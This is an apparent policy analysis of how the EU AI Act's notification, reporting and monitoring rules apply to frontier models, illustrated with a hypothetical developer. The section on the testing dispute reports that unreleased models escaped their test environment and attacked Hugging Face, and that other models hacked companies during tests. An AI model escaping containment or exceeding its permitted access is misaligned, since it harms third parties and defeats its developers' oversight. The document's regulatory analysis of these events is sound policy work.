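### Does compute still indicate capability?

This design depends on compute being a good enough guide to which models deserve attention. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that, as training methods improved, the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model two years later with about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP,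 far below the EU's threshold.

That estimate is based on how well models predict text, not how well they can hack a computer, and its data end before developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning. The rate may be quite different now, but there's little doubt about the direction, so a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. As training budgets grow, more unremarkable models exceed it, while more of the models below it are capable enough to matter. Raising the threshold would exempt some of the unremarkable models but miss even more of the capable ones.

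Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, and shouldn't by itself determine which precautions a developer must take. No other measure is so easy to calculate, so hard to manipulate and available so early. Developers also still use compute to predict performance. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that contests its classification can submit benchmark forecasts based on "scaling analyses", which extrapolate from smaller training runs.

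For notification, this is a good defence against the objection that the threshold covers too many models. If Lanner has to report an unremarkable model, it loses a few hours. The defence is weaker when the same threshold triggers expensive duties, as it does in the EU. Developers of systemic-risk models there also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft, even while they contest the classification.

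The defence is also weak for capable models below the threshold, because officials can't look more closely at a model that the filter has already let through. The Commission can designate such a model, or change the threshold and add benchmarks. But it can only designate a model it knows about, and for an unreleased one it would probably depend on the developer to volunteer the information. A modest improvement would be to require developers to give notice of any model they expect to match the abilities of their own models already over the threshold, regardless of its training compute. Developers already make such forecasts when they decide what to train.

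### Distilled models and extra computation in use

Distillation is the clearest example of how a capable model can stay below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which gives the student much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher.

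Suppose a rival of Lanner's uses Dunlin to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training text, then trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on them. Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The rival must also count the compute used to generate the text. Generation needs only the prediction step, at about two operations per parameter for each token, so it adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 4.9 × 10^24, about half the threshold. If the rival had generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, the total would have been about 4.1 × 10^25, and it would have had to notify. The outcome depends on how much text the rival discarded, which has little to do with how dangerous the student is.

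The position is different when a developer shrinks its own model. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law blog, the guidelines keep smaller variants within the definition of a general-purpose model if the larger models they came from met it. This follows from the Commission's broad view of what counts as a single model over its lifecycle. This reading makes it harder for developers to avoid the rules by releasing only the small version, but it doesn't cover a competitor that copies the model's abilities from outside.

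Extra computation during use is harder to address. A finished model often gives better answers if it works longer on each question, or if it produces many answers and another program picks the best. None of this is training compute, so a model below the threshold stays below it however much computation its users devote to a problem. That computation has to be counted only if the developer later trains a model on the resulting answers and hasn't made them public. To cover extra computation during use, a law would have to require developers to test models at the highest level of computation they intend to offer, and to notify if the results exceed a capability threshold.

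### Modified models

Another company can also change a model after its developer has finished with it. The European Commission regards that company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change meets this test if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Dunlin, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that exceeds it takes on the duties for systemic-risk models, including notification.

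If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the line is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model. That is stricter than the line for a company that knows how much compute Dunlin used, so modifiers have a reason to ask developers for the figure.

The European Commission uses a fraction because training a large model on a given dataset takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed number would treat the two unequally. It concedes that few modifications currently reach a third. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, since most companies can adapt models without taking on a developer's duties.

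That is reasonable for a bank that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' letters. It works much less well for safety, because someone can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission describes the one-third figure as only indicative, so it could still treat such a change as significant, but the person making it would have little reason to send a notice. The rule can also miss a chain of modifications. If three companies in turn each add a quarter to the compute of the model they receive, the total nearly doubles without any of them reaching the one-third threshold. A better trigger for dangerous modifications would be removing a model's safeguards and then distributing it, with no minimum compute.

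### Foreign models with open weights

A developer's location doesn't exempt it from EU law. If a company in China or the United States uploads a model's weights to a public site where people in the EU can download them, the European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market and the company to be its provider. Open release exempts a developer from some documentation duties, unless the model is a systemic-risk model.

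Suppose instead that the foreign developer clearly excludes the EU in its terms, and a European company builds the model into a product anyway. Responsibility then passes to the European company as the new provider. This formally closes a loophole, but the company may know almost nothing about how the original developer trained the model. If parameter and token counts have been published, it could use them to estimate compute and send the Commission that estimate. It couldn't supply the developer's private test results, and its notice would come long after training.

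An authority also has less leverage over a foreign developer with no European staff or sales. Officials will have to rely more on watching public repositories for such developers' models and testing what appears there. Open-weight models are the easiest to test, because an authority can download them without asking anyone.

### Models used only inside the developer

A rule tied to release won't produce a notice for a model that its developer never offers to anyone else. But the European Commission counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If Lanner's engineers rely on Dunlin to write the code for a product they sell in Europe, Dunlin might count as placed on the market. If they only use it to generate ideas for the next model, Lanner can argue that it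 doesn't count.

Pistillo reads the AI Act more broadly. Under Recital 97, a developer places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The Act defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Since a model usually needs other software before it can do useful work, the law would cover most serious internal deployment. Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be strange, because the law would then cover narrower, less capable internal systems but not the ones most likely to pose a systemic risk.

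This is a plausible reading of an unclear text, but if Lanner's engineers and servers are all in California, it's hard to say that the company uses Dunlin in the Union. Pistillo suggests that the law might still apply if European staff use the model's output. But a regulator that had to prove this before it could ask about the model would already need the information it was trying to get. California's law avoids the problem by expressly requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

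### The dispute over testing

Even on the broad reading, it's doubtful whether EU law covers a model that its developer is still testing. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (MLex, 2026). Anthropic then said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both companies briefed the Commission, Reuters reported (Foo, 2026). But Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained of one escape that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web.

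Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to count an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

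The Commission has given two answers. It told MLex that internal use, including the kind of testing the two companies did, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. An unnamed official gave Euronews a narrower position, which Bot Mutiny quotes: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." On this view, the law applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If testing can count as market placement, a developer may owe the authority information before anything goes wrong. Under the official's narrower reading, the authority can get an incident report but no advance notice.

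Pistillo proposes reconciling the provisions by reading Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external. A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. To distinguish this from research aimed at products, he borrows two criteria from the EU's chemicals law, which exempts small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions from some duties. A small model built to study how neural networks represent ideas would qualify for the exemption, but a model that engineers use to speed up the training of commercial models would not.

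The comparison helps but doesn't settle much because, as Pistillo acknowledges, some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and today's basic research may shape next year's product. He also finds it unclear which stages of development Article 2(8) exempts. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raises the opposite concern, arguing that the exemptions often don't fit the way AI researchers work, so the Act may apply to them unexpectedly.

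The notification duty can apply before training ends, which is evidence against the broadest reading of the exemption. A legal note from Lexis+ also reports that a Commission question-and-answer paper lists notification among the duties related to the development stage. If the exemption removed every duty before release, this part of the law would have almost no effect. The argument is strongest for a model that the developer intends to sell in the EU. A company that plans to keep its model to itself can reply that it isn't a provider, since the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market.

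Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer, and the question may reach it if the Commission opens formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this could happen in December 2026 or January 2027. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment doesn't provide enough legal certainty and that the law would need updating if the exemption proved that broad.

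The update to notification rules could be quite small. Legislators could require a notice before any training run expected to exceed the threshold, whether or not the developer plans to release the model, and leave the exemption in place for other duties. Most academic research uses far too little compute to be affected. This rule wouldn't have prevented the escapes in July, but if the models were over the threshold, officials would have known they existed and could have asked how the companies planned to contain them.

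## What must developers tell the European Union, and what has it done with the answers?

The EU collects most of its information about systemic-risk models in two documents. The AI Act requires developers to submit a short notice, triggered by the compute threshold. Developers that follow a voluntary code of practice also submit a long report on the model's risks, due when they release the model. The Commission therefore learns little from these documents before release. It has been able to compel further answers only since August 2026, and it has published so little about the notices that outsiders can't tell how well they work.

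### The notice

Article 51 of the AI Act places a model in the systemic-risk class if it is capable enough, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or if the Commission decides it belongs there.

Article 52's two-week deadline for the notice does not depend on the release date. Lanner, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, could postpone the release of its model Dunlin from September to December and would still have to submit the notice in January. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could offer it to millions of Europeans without having to submit a notice.

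The notice can be very short. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks for the compute estimate to only two significant digits, along with the method behind it. That method partly determines what else officials learn. An estimate based on hardware would probably reveal how many chips Lanner plans to use and for how long, while one based on the model's design would reveal the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Officials would learn nothing from either about Dunlin's safeguards or release date.

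Notification seems to involve little formal process. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* only tells developers who need to notify to contact the AI Office.

### Contesting the classification

A developer can argue in its notice that its model, "exceptionally", doesn't pose systemic risks. The developer has to supply the evidence, which under the European Commission's guidelines must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have an easier case than Lanner.

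The Commission asks a developer that contests its classification for benchmark results or forecasts, and strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, size, training data, training techniques and expected use of tools. Oddly, this means a developer that thinks its model is unremarkable tells the Commission far more at this stage than one that accepts that its model is among the most advanced in the world.

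Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission has to send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the Commission's file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. Delay hurts the developer, because its systemic-risk duties continue until the Commission accepts the arguments and notifies it.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter anticipated this. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Many of those models would be well behind the best ones, so their developers would have good reason to contest the presumption.

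### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model that no developer has told it about. The consequences depend on why there was no notice.

If a model is below the compute threshold but the Commission concludes that it is equivalent to the most advanced models, the developer has done nothing wrong, and its duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. If the model was over the threshold and the developer didn't notify the Commission, the Commission treats the duties as having applied since the model passed the threshold, and it can also fine the developer. Suppose Lanner never sent a notice and the Commission discovered Dunlin in November. Lanner would have been in breach of the systemic-risk duties since March, when Dunlin's training run passed the threshold. A developer therefore can't postpone its duties by hiding a model, although it may avoid them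 altogether if nobody discovers the model.

The independent scientific panel that can alert the Commission to such models was of little help at first. The European Commission's August announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), notes that the panel's 60 experts had only recently met for the first time. For most of the first year, the Commission would have had to find unreported models by itself.

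A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and only with detailed new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Rivals could overtake the model in that time, which might be a good reason to remove it from the class. However, Article 52 allows reassessment only for models that the Commission designated under its equivalence criteria. It has no comparable procedure for a model that entered the class because of its training compute and has since fallen behind.

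The article's last paragraph requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information.

### The model report

The AI Act doesn't specify in detail how developers of systemic-risk models should meet their safety duties or what they should send the AI Office to prove that they have. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits developers that sign it to producing a "Safety and Security Model Report" for each model, though similar models can share one.

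In the report, the developer first describes the model's architecture, training method and data, abilities and tendencies, and explains how it differs in these respects from the developer's other models. The developer must also say how people have used the model so far, including any use in developing or testing other models. If Lanner's engineers had worked with Dunlin since June, the report would be the AI Office's first guaranteed account of that work. Lanner would also have to provide Dunlin's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything) and list the topics on which Dunlin should refuse instructions.

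The developer must then justify going ahead by explaining in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. It must also state the conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold, which is valuable because officials can check those conditions later. If Lanner wrote that Dunlin was safe as long as nobody could break a cyberattack into innocent-looking steps, it would have to revise the report after a single successful demonstration.

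The developer must also provide all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and compare those risks with and without its safeguards. It must explain how it ran and scored each test, so an official could find out whether it had counted refusals as successes or failures. But the code doesn't require companies to score refusals the same way.

The developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder to show officials only flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss dangerous behavior. If a model behaves dangerously in 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of the five will show it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If it does so in 1% of attempts, the chance is only about 5%, and officials would need roughly 300 samples to raise it to 95%. The code lets the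 AI Office ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, and the Office would have to do so routinely to detect rare but serious failures.

The report also covers safeguards and their limitations, protection against theft, and the findings of independent evaluators. A developer that used none has to justify this. The developer also outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models, and how its future models may differ. It has to report discoveries that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient architecture, or signs that people can no longer follow a model's written reasoning as easily. An authority could hardly learn about these plans and discoveries by testing a finished product.

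Small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail. Other companies must submit the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. That exception could keep findings about the gravest risks out of the report. For example, an American developer that had tested a model against classified information about nuclear weapons might have to leave out the results.

### When the report arrives

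Under the code, the developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The developer has to complete a full risk assessment before then, but it doesn't have to give officials time to read the report before the release.

A developer may also delay the report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim report. The interim report contains the reasons for going ahead and any changes to the wider risks, but it doesn't have to include the detailed test results. If Lanner released Dunlin on Monday 6 September, the AI Office might not see those results until 27 September. If a model's weights can be downloaded, harm could occur during those three weeks, before the AI Office has seen the results.

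The AI Office does receive one document earlier, and the timing depends on the Article 52 notice. Companies that sign the code must adopt a "framework" describing how they assess risks, which risks they will accept and what safeguards they will add as models become more dangerous. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model in a higher risk category than any of its existing ones. Under Samwald and colleagues' text, a developer must finalise its framework within four weeks of its notice and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office access within five business days.

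Suppose Lanner has no framework yet and sends its notice on Monday 25 January. It would have to finalise the framework by 22 February and share it by 1 March, the day it starts training Dunlin.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | Compute estimate and method |
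| Framework | Within five business days of the developer finalising it | Acceptable risks, planned safeguards and forecasts of riskier models |
| Interim report, if the full one is late | Promptly | Reasons for going ahead and changes to wider risks |
| Full model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Test results, safeguards, outside reviews and plans |
| Updated report | Usually within five business days of the developer confirming the update | Revised information and a record of changes |

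Developers must update the report when something seriously undermines their case for the model's safety, such as a major incident, a new ability or access to new tools. If the cause is an upgrade, they must update the report before releasing the upgrade. For their most capable models, they must also send a fresh report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model counts as no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe.

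Together, the documents cover almost everything that the 2023 and 2024 proposals called for in a notice. They are weakest for the period between March and September, when Lanner trains Dunlin, tests it and starts using it internally. The European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, and a willing developer could share its results as it got them. But neither the notice nor the report requires a developer to tell the AI Office in May that its model has turned out more dangerous than expected.

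### Developers that didn't sign

The Article 52 notice is compulsory for everyone, but the model report is a commitment that companies make by signing the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the model report. Meta hasn't signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of downloadable models, isn't on the Commission's list.

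A company that does not sign the code still has to meet the same legal duties and show how it meets them. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects such a company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. The guidelines also warn that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about what they are doing. For companies that have signed, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code, and it may count their compliance in their favour when setting a fine.

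This is a reasonable way to make a voluntary code attractive, but it means the AI Office gets its least standardised information about the companies that may be hardest to supervise. A company outside the code could choose its own headings and level of detail, and it has no fixed deadline like the one for the model report. Officials could ask for the missing parts, but they would have to know what to ask for, with fewer comparable documents to help them.

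### A year without enforcement powers

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the following year the Commission couldn't compel answers or impose fines. It could already accept or reject a developer's arguments and designate models, so a company that ignored the notification rule still risked designation.

The Commission presented this as a period of adjustment. It invited companies that expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply, and it promised particular consideration to developers releasing their first systemic-risk model. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of companies that have signed the code, which works on applying the code consistently. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, described supervision in this period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He saw it at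 first hand, but only from the industry's side.

Developers did not cooperate fully, most visibly on the public summaries of training data. Many had provided only cursory information or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and some didn't respond to the Commission's informal questions about copyright. Because notices to the Commission are confidential, only the Commission could tell if some developers were equally careless with them.

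For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this deadline to a model's whole lifecycle, which seems to include later versions built on the same pre-training run. Its files may therefore omit some older models that people still use.

### The requests of August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained enforcement powers under four articles of the Act. Article 91 lets it demand information, Article 92 lets it evaluate models, and Article 93 lets it order developers to reduce risks or take a model off the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €40 billion could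 be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Before fining a company that doesn't answer, the Commission would normally take an intermediate step. Euractiv reports that the Commission can issue another request, after which the company risks a fine.

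The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", a label Mätzler considers misleading. The Office also asked developers of systemic-risk models about their duties to assess and reduce risks.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that week that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. It also asked how they monitor the use of their models after release. It didn't send these questions to every developer, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Separately, officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. By 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*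 (2026) was describing demands to dozens of companies, but most of those demands seem to have concerned copyright rather than safety.

The safety questions overlap a good deal with the model report, which should already describe a developer's security measures and the access it gives evaluators. The AI Office may have had to ask because some recipients hadn't signed the code or didn't yet owe a report. Others may have sent vague reports, or officials may have wanted to check a report against a formal answer that carries penalties. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

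A little more is known about OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent them requests after hacking incidents involving their models because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Signing the code and cooperating voluntarily evidently didn't give officials everything they needed.

The requests are the clearest sign so far that the AI Office is using its information to ask better questions. But the Commission hasn't publicly linked any of them to an Article 52 notice. The publicly known reasons for them are security incidents, unanswered informal queries and missing training summaries. The notices may still have helped, for example by giving officials a list of companies to contact, but that is a guess.

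### Who reads the answers

After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

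A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures in July: 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. If 15 companies are subject to the systemic-risk duties, the safety team has about two and a half people for each. That is enough to read the reports carefully and question the companies about them, but probably not to also run independent tests, handle incidents and judge contested classifications, especially if the number of models grows into the hundreds.

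The leaders of the code's safety drafting wanted a safety unit of 100 staff. They praised the skill of the existing staff but wrote that urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI. They proposed a separate foresight team and recommended recruiting as Britain's AI Security Institute does, by approaching leading experts directly, paying them unusually well for government and hiring them quickly. A foresight team fits the code's design. Frameworks contain forecasts of more dangerous models, and model reports contain plans for the next six months, but somebody has to combine them and work out what the Commission should prepare for.

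The Commission has since proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the safety team, which is unlikely, it would have 76 people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that the office should focus its limited resources on the few developers of the most capable models. That seems right while the staff remains this small. It would mean giving many notices only a quick check.

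The office has outside help. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to Mythos. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, whose responsibilities include model testing. In August the Commission opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations. An engineer could use it to reveal that their employer had failed to notify the Commission of a training run.

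### Rules for examining models

The Commission needs to examine models as well as read developers' reports. Article 92 gives it the power to do so, but the EU is still working out the detailed rules. The Commission has proposed a draft regulation on evaluations and enforcement proceedings. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the draft in April for providing "much-needed legal certainty" and made seven recommendations aimed at making evaluations rigorous and independent.

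The Commission is also looking at evaluators who work for neither the government nor the developer. It acknowledged in 2025 that this profession was still developing and that its methods might be inconsistent. The AI Office has since held a workshop on the qualifications evaluators should have. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces another workshop for January 2027, on "embedded evaluations", in which independent experts work inside a company for an extended period, with employee-like access to models, systems, staff and documents.

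For the workshop, the AI Office asks whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, logs of that use, and records of incidents. It asks whether evaluators should hear in advance about new training methods, and whether they should be there continuously or visit periodically. Other questions cover who should grade evaluators, how much of their findings they may publish, and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact those findings.

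Embedded evaluators could observe what happens between Lanner's notice in January and its report in September. An evaluator at Lanner in May would see the alarming test result when the engineers did, and in June could watch what happened when they started using Dunlin for their own work. But the AI Office would learn more only if the evaluator could tell it promptly. A right to report serious concerns directly to the office, without the company's consent, would probably matter more than a right to publish a redacted paper months later. For now, the idea is under consultation among experts, and developers have no duty to let evaluators in.

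### The missing numbers

The European Commission has not published the number of models that developers have notified. Its page on Article 52 sets out the duty to publish a list of systemic-risk models but doesn't link to one. Its announcement of the start of enforcement gives no number of models, and its page on the code lists companies, some of which may have no model over the threshold. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission also declined to say which versions of models were available in the EU.

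Article 52 sets no date for the first list. Caution about publishing is reasonable where a notice could reveal a training run that rivals don't know about, or where a developer may be contesting its model's classification. Neither reason applies to a well-known model that has been on sale for a year and whose developer accepts its classification.

Without a list or a count, outsiders can't judge whether developers obey the law. Independent researchers can estimate the training compute of many released models. If the Commission published a list, they could compare it with their estimates and ask about any large model that was missing, such as one from a Chinese developer. At present they can't tell whether the developer of such a model failed to notify, persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk, or is relying on the extra time for older models.

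Outsiders also cannot judge how well the procedure works. Only the Commission and the companies know how many notices arrived before training, as the law intends, and how many came after the model was finished. Nor is it public how many classifications were contested or how long the Commission takes to decide them. Those figures would be very useful to legislators who want to know whether 10^25 FLOP is still a sensible threshold.

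The lack of a public list also creates a practical problem for companies that modify models. They have to ask the original developer whether its model was in the systemic-risk class, instead of looking it up.

The Commission could fix most of this without exposing anyone's secrets. It could publish a list of only the released models, with each model's name and the date it entered the class. Once a year, it could also publish the total number of notices, the share that arrived before training, and the number of classifications that developers successfully contested. Annual totals would reveal very little about any single training run, and the AI Office should already have the figures.

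## How does notification work together with monitoring of the market?

The Commission can compare the notices it receives with the models people actually use, which outsiders can't do. This requires market monitoring, meaning continuing observation of the models on the market and the harm they cause. Notices give an authority a list of known models and some of the developers' predictions about them. Monitoring shows which models are in use, what has gone wrong, and which models nobody notified. The EU's monitoring still needs a lot of work. In 2026, the EU learned of several serious incidents only because companies chose to report them or outside researchers published them.

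### Comparing notices, models and incidents

Suppose that in December an authority compares three lists: the notices it has received, the models that people can buy or download, and the incident reports. Lanner, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, has notified the authority of two models. A rival sells Knot, a small model it trained on Dunlin's output.

| Model | Notice | On the market | Incident reports | What the combination may mean |
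|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunlin, from Lanner | Yes | Yes | 8 | The ordinary case; officials can check Lanner's predictions |
| Godwit, from Lanner | Yes | No | 0 | Lanner cancelled it, delayed it or uses it only internally |
| Sanderling, a foreign model with downloadable weights | No | Yes | 0 | It is exempt, or its developer broke the law |
| Knot, from Lanner's rival | No | Yes | 2 | The compute threshold may have missed a dangerous model |
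| Unidentified | No | No | 1 | Someone's internal or stolen model may have caused harm |

The authority can learn a lot from Dunlin even though nothing is missing. Lanner may have predicted that its safeguards would stop people from splitting a cyberattack into innocent-looking steps. If three of the eight incidents involved requests split this way, the prediction was wrong, and officials should be sceptical when Lanner submits the same kind of test for its next model.

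*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that, without separate estimates of use and harm, an authority can't distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one. Suppose a model called Dunlin has eight incident reports and 40 million users, while another, Knot, has two reports and 2 million users. Dunlin has more reports, but only 0.2 per million users, compared with 1 per million for Knot. Two reports are too few to prove anything, but they justify a closer look at Knot.

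Officials can start with the published figures for Sanderling. If it has 250 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 12 trillion tokens, the formula from earlier gives 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is over the EU's threshold even if the estimate is 30% too high. The developer might still have an innocent explanation, such as the extra time the law allows for older models. The absence of incident reports is not reassuring, because people run downloaded models on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do.

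Monitoring is hardest when the model involved is unidentified. For example, a hospital might report an attack by an AI agent without being able to tell which model was behind it. Officials would have no leads without the notices, which show that Lanner has a large model that isn't on sale and give the name of someone to call.

### The EU's channels

The AI Office has broad power to monitor developers. *Article 89*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets it take "the necessary actions" to check that they follow the Act and any code they have signed. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so the quality of the monitoring depends on the office's resources. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, has a contract to support the office's work on loss of control, according to Schwab and colleagues. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing models from Anthropic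 and OpenAI, as Cornelißen reports.

The independent scientific panel can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can do this when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The second ground suits cases like Sanderling. An alert has to name a contact at the developer and explain the facts and reasons behind it. After informing the board of national representatives, the Commission may use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

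At least 31 of the panel's 60 experts, a simple majority, must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. This protects developers from alerts based on one member's hunch, but it could be slow in an emergency. The panel has helped in less formal ways. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on loss of control, and it then contributed questions for the Commission to ask OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) describes this work and mentions no formal alert.

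Three further channels opened in the summer of 2026. Through one, companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that its developer has broken the rules for general-purpose AI models. These companies are well placed to report problems because they see how a model fails with real customers. But they have to identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission promises confidentiality, though a small company may still hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace.

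Members of the public have a separate complaints tool for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained the underlying model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes complaints about developers' main duties for the models themselves. The third channel, for whistleblowers, is the only one that allows anonymity.

No complaint form is designed for reporting a missing notice. The notification duty is in Article 52, but the channel for product builders covers Articles 53 to 55, and the public tool covers only systems. A researcher who calculated that Sanderling was over the threshold could write to the AI Office or persuade the scientific panel to act, but would have no formal right of complaint. The Commission could easily fix this by adding a form for suspected unnotified models, with space for the compute estimate.

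Monitoring also depends on national authorities, which supervise most AI products built by other companies. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A fault in Dunlin might therefore first appear in a country where nobody is clearly responsible for receiving reports of it.

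### Monitoring competition in Britain

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began reviewing the market for foundation models in 2023 to find out whether a few companies could come to control it. In an April 2024 update, the CMA identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It worried that these companies could restrict access to chips and data, steer customers towards their own models, or use partnerships to weaken rivals.

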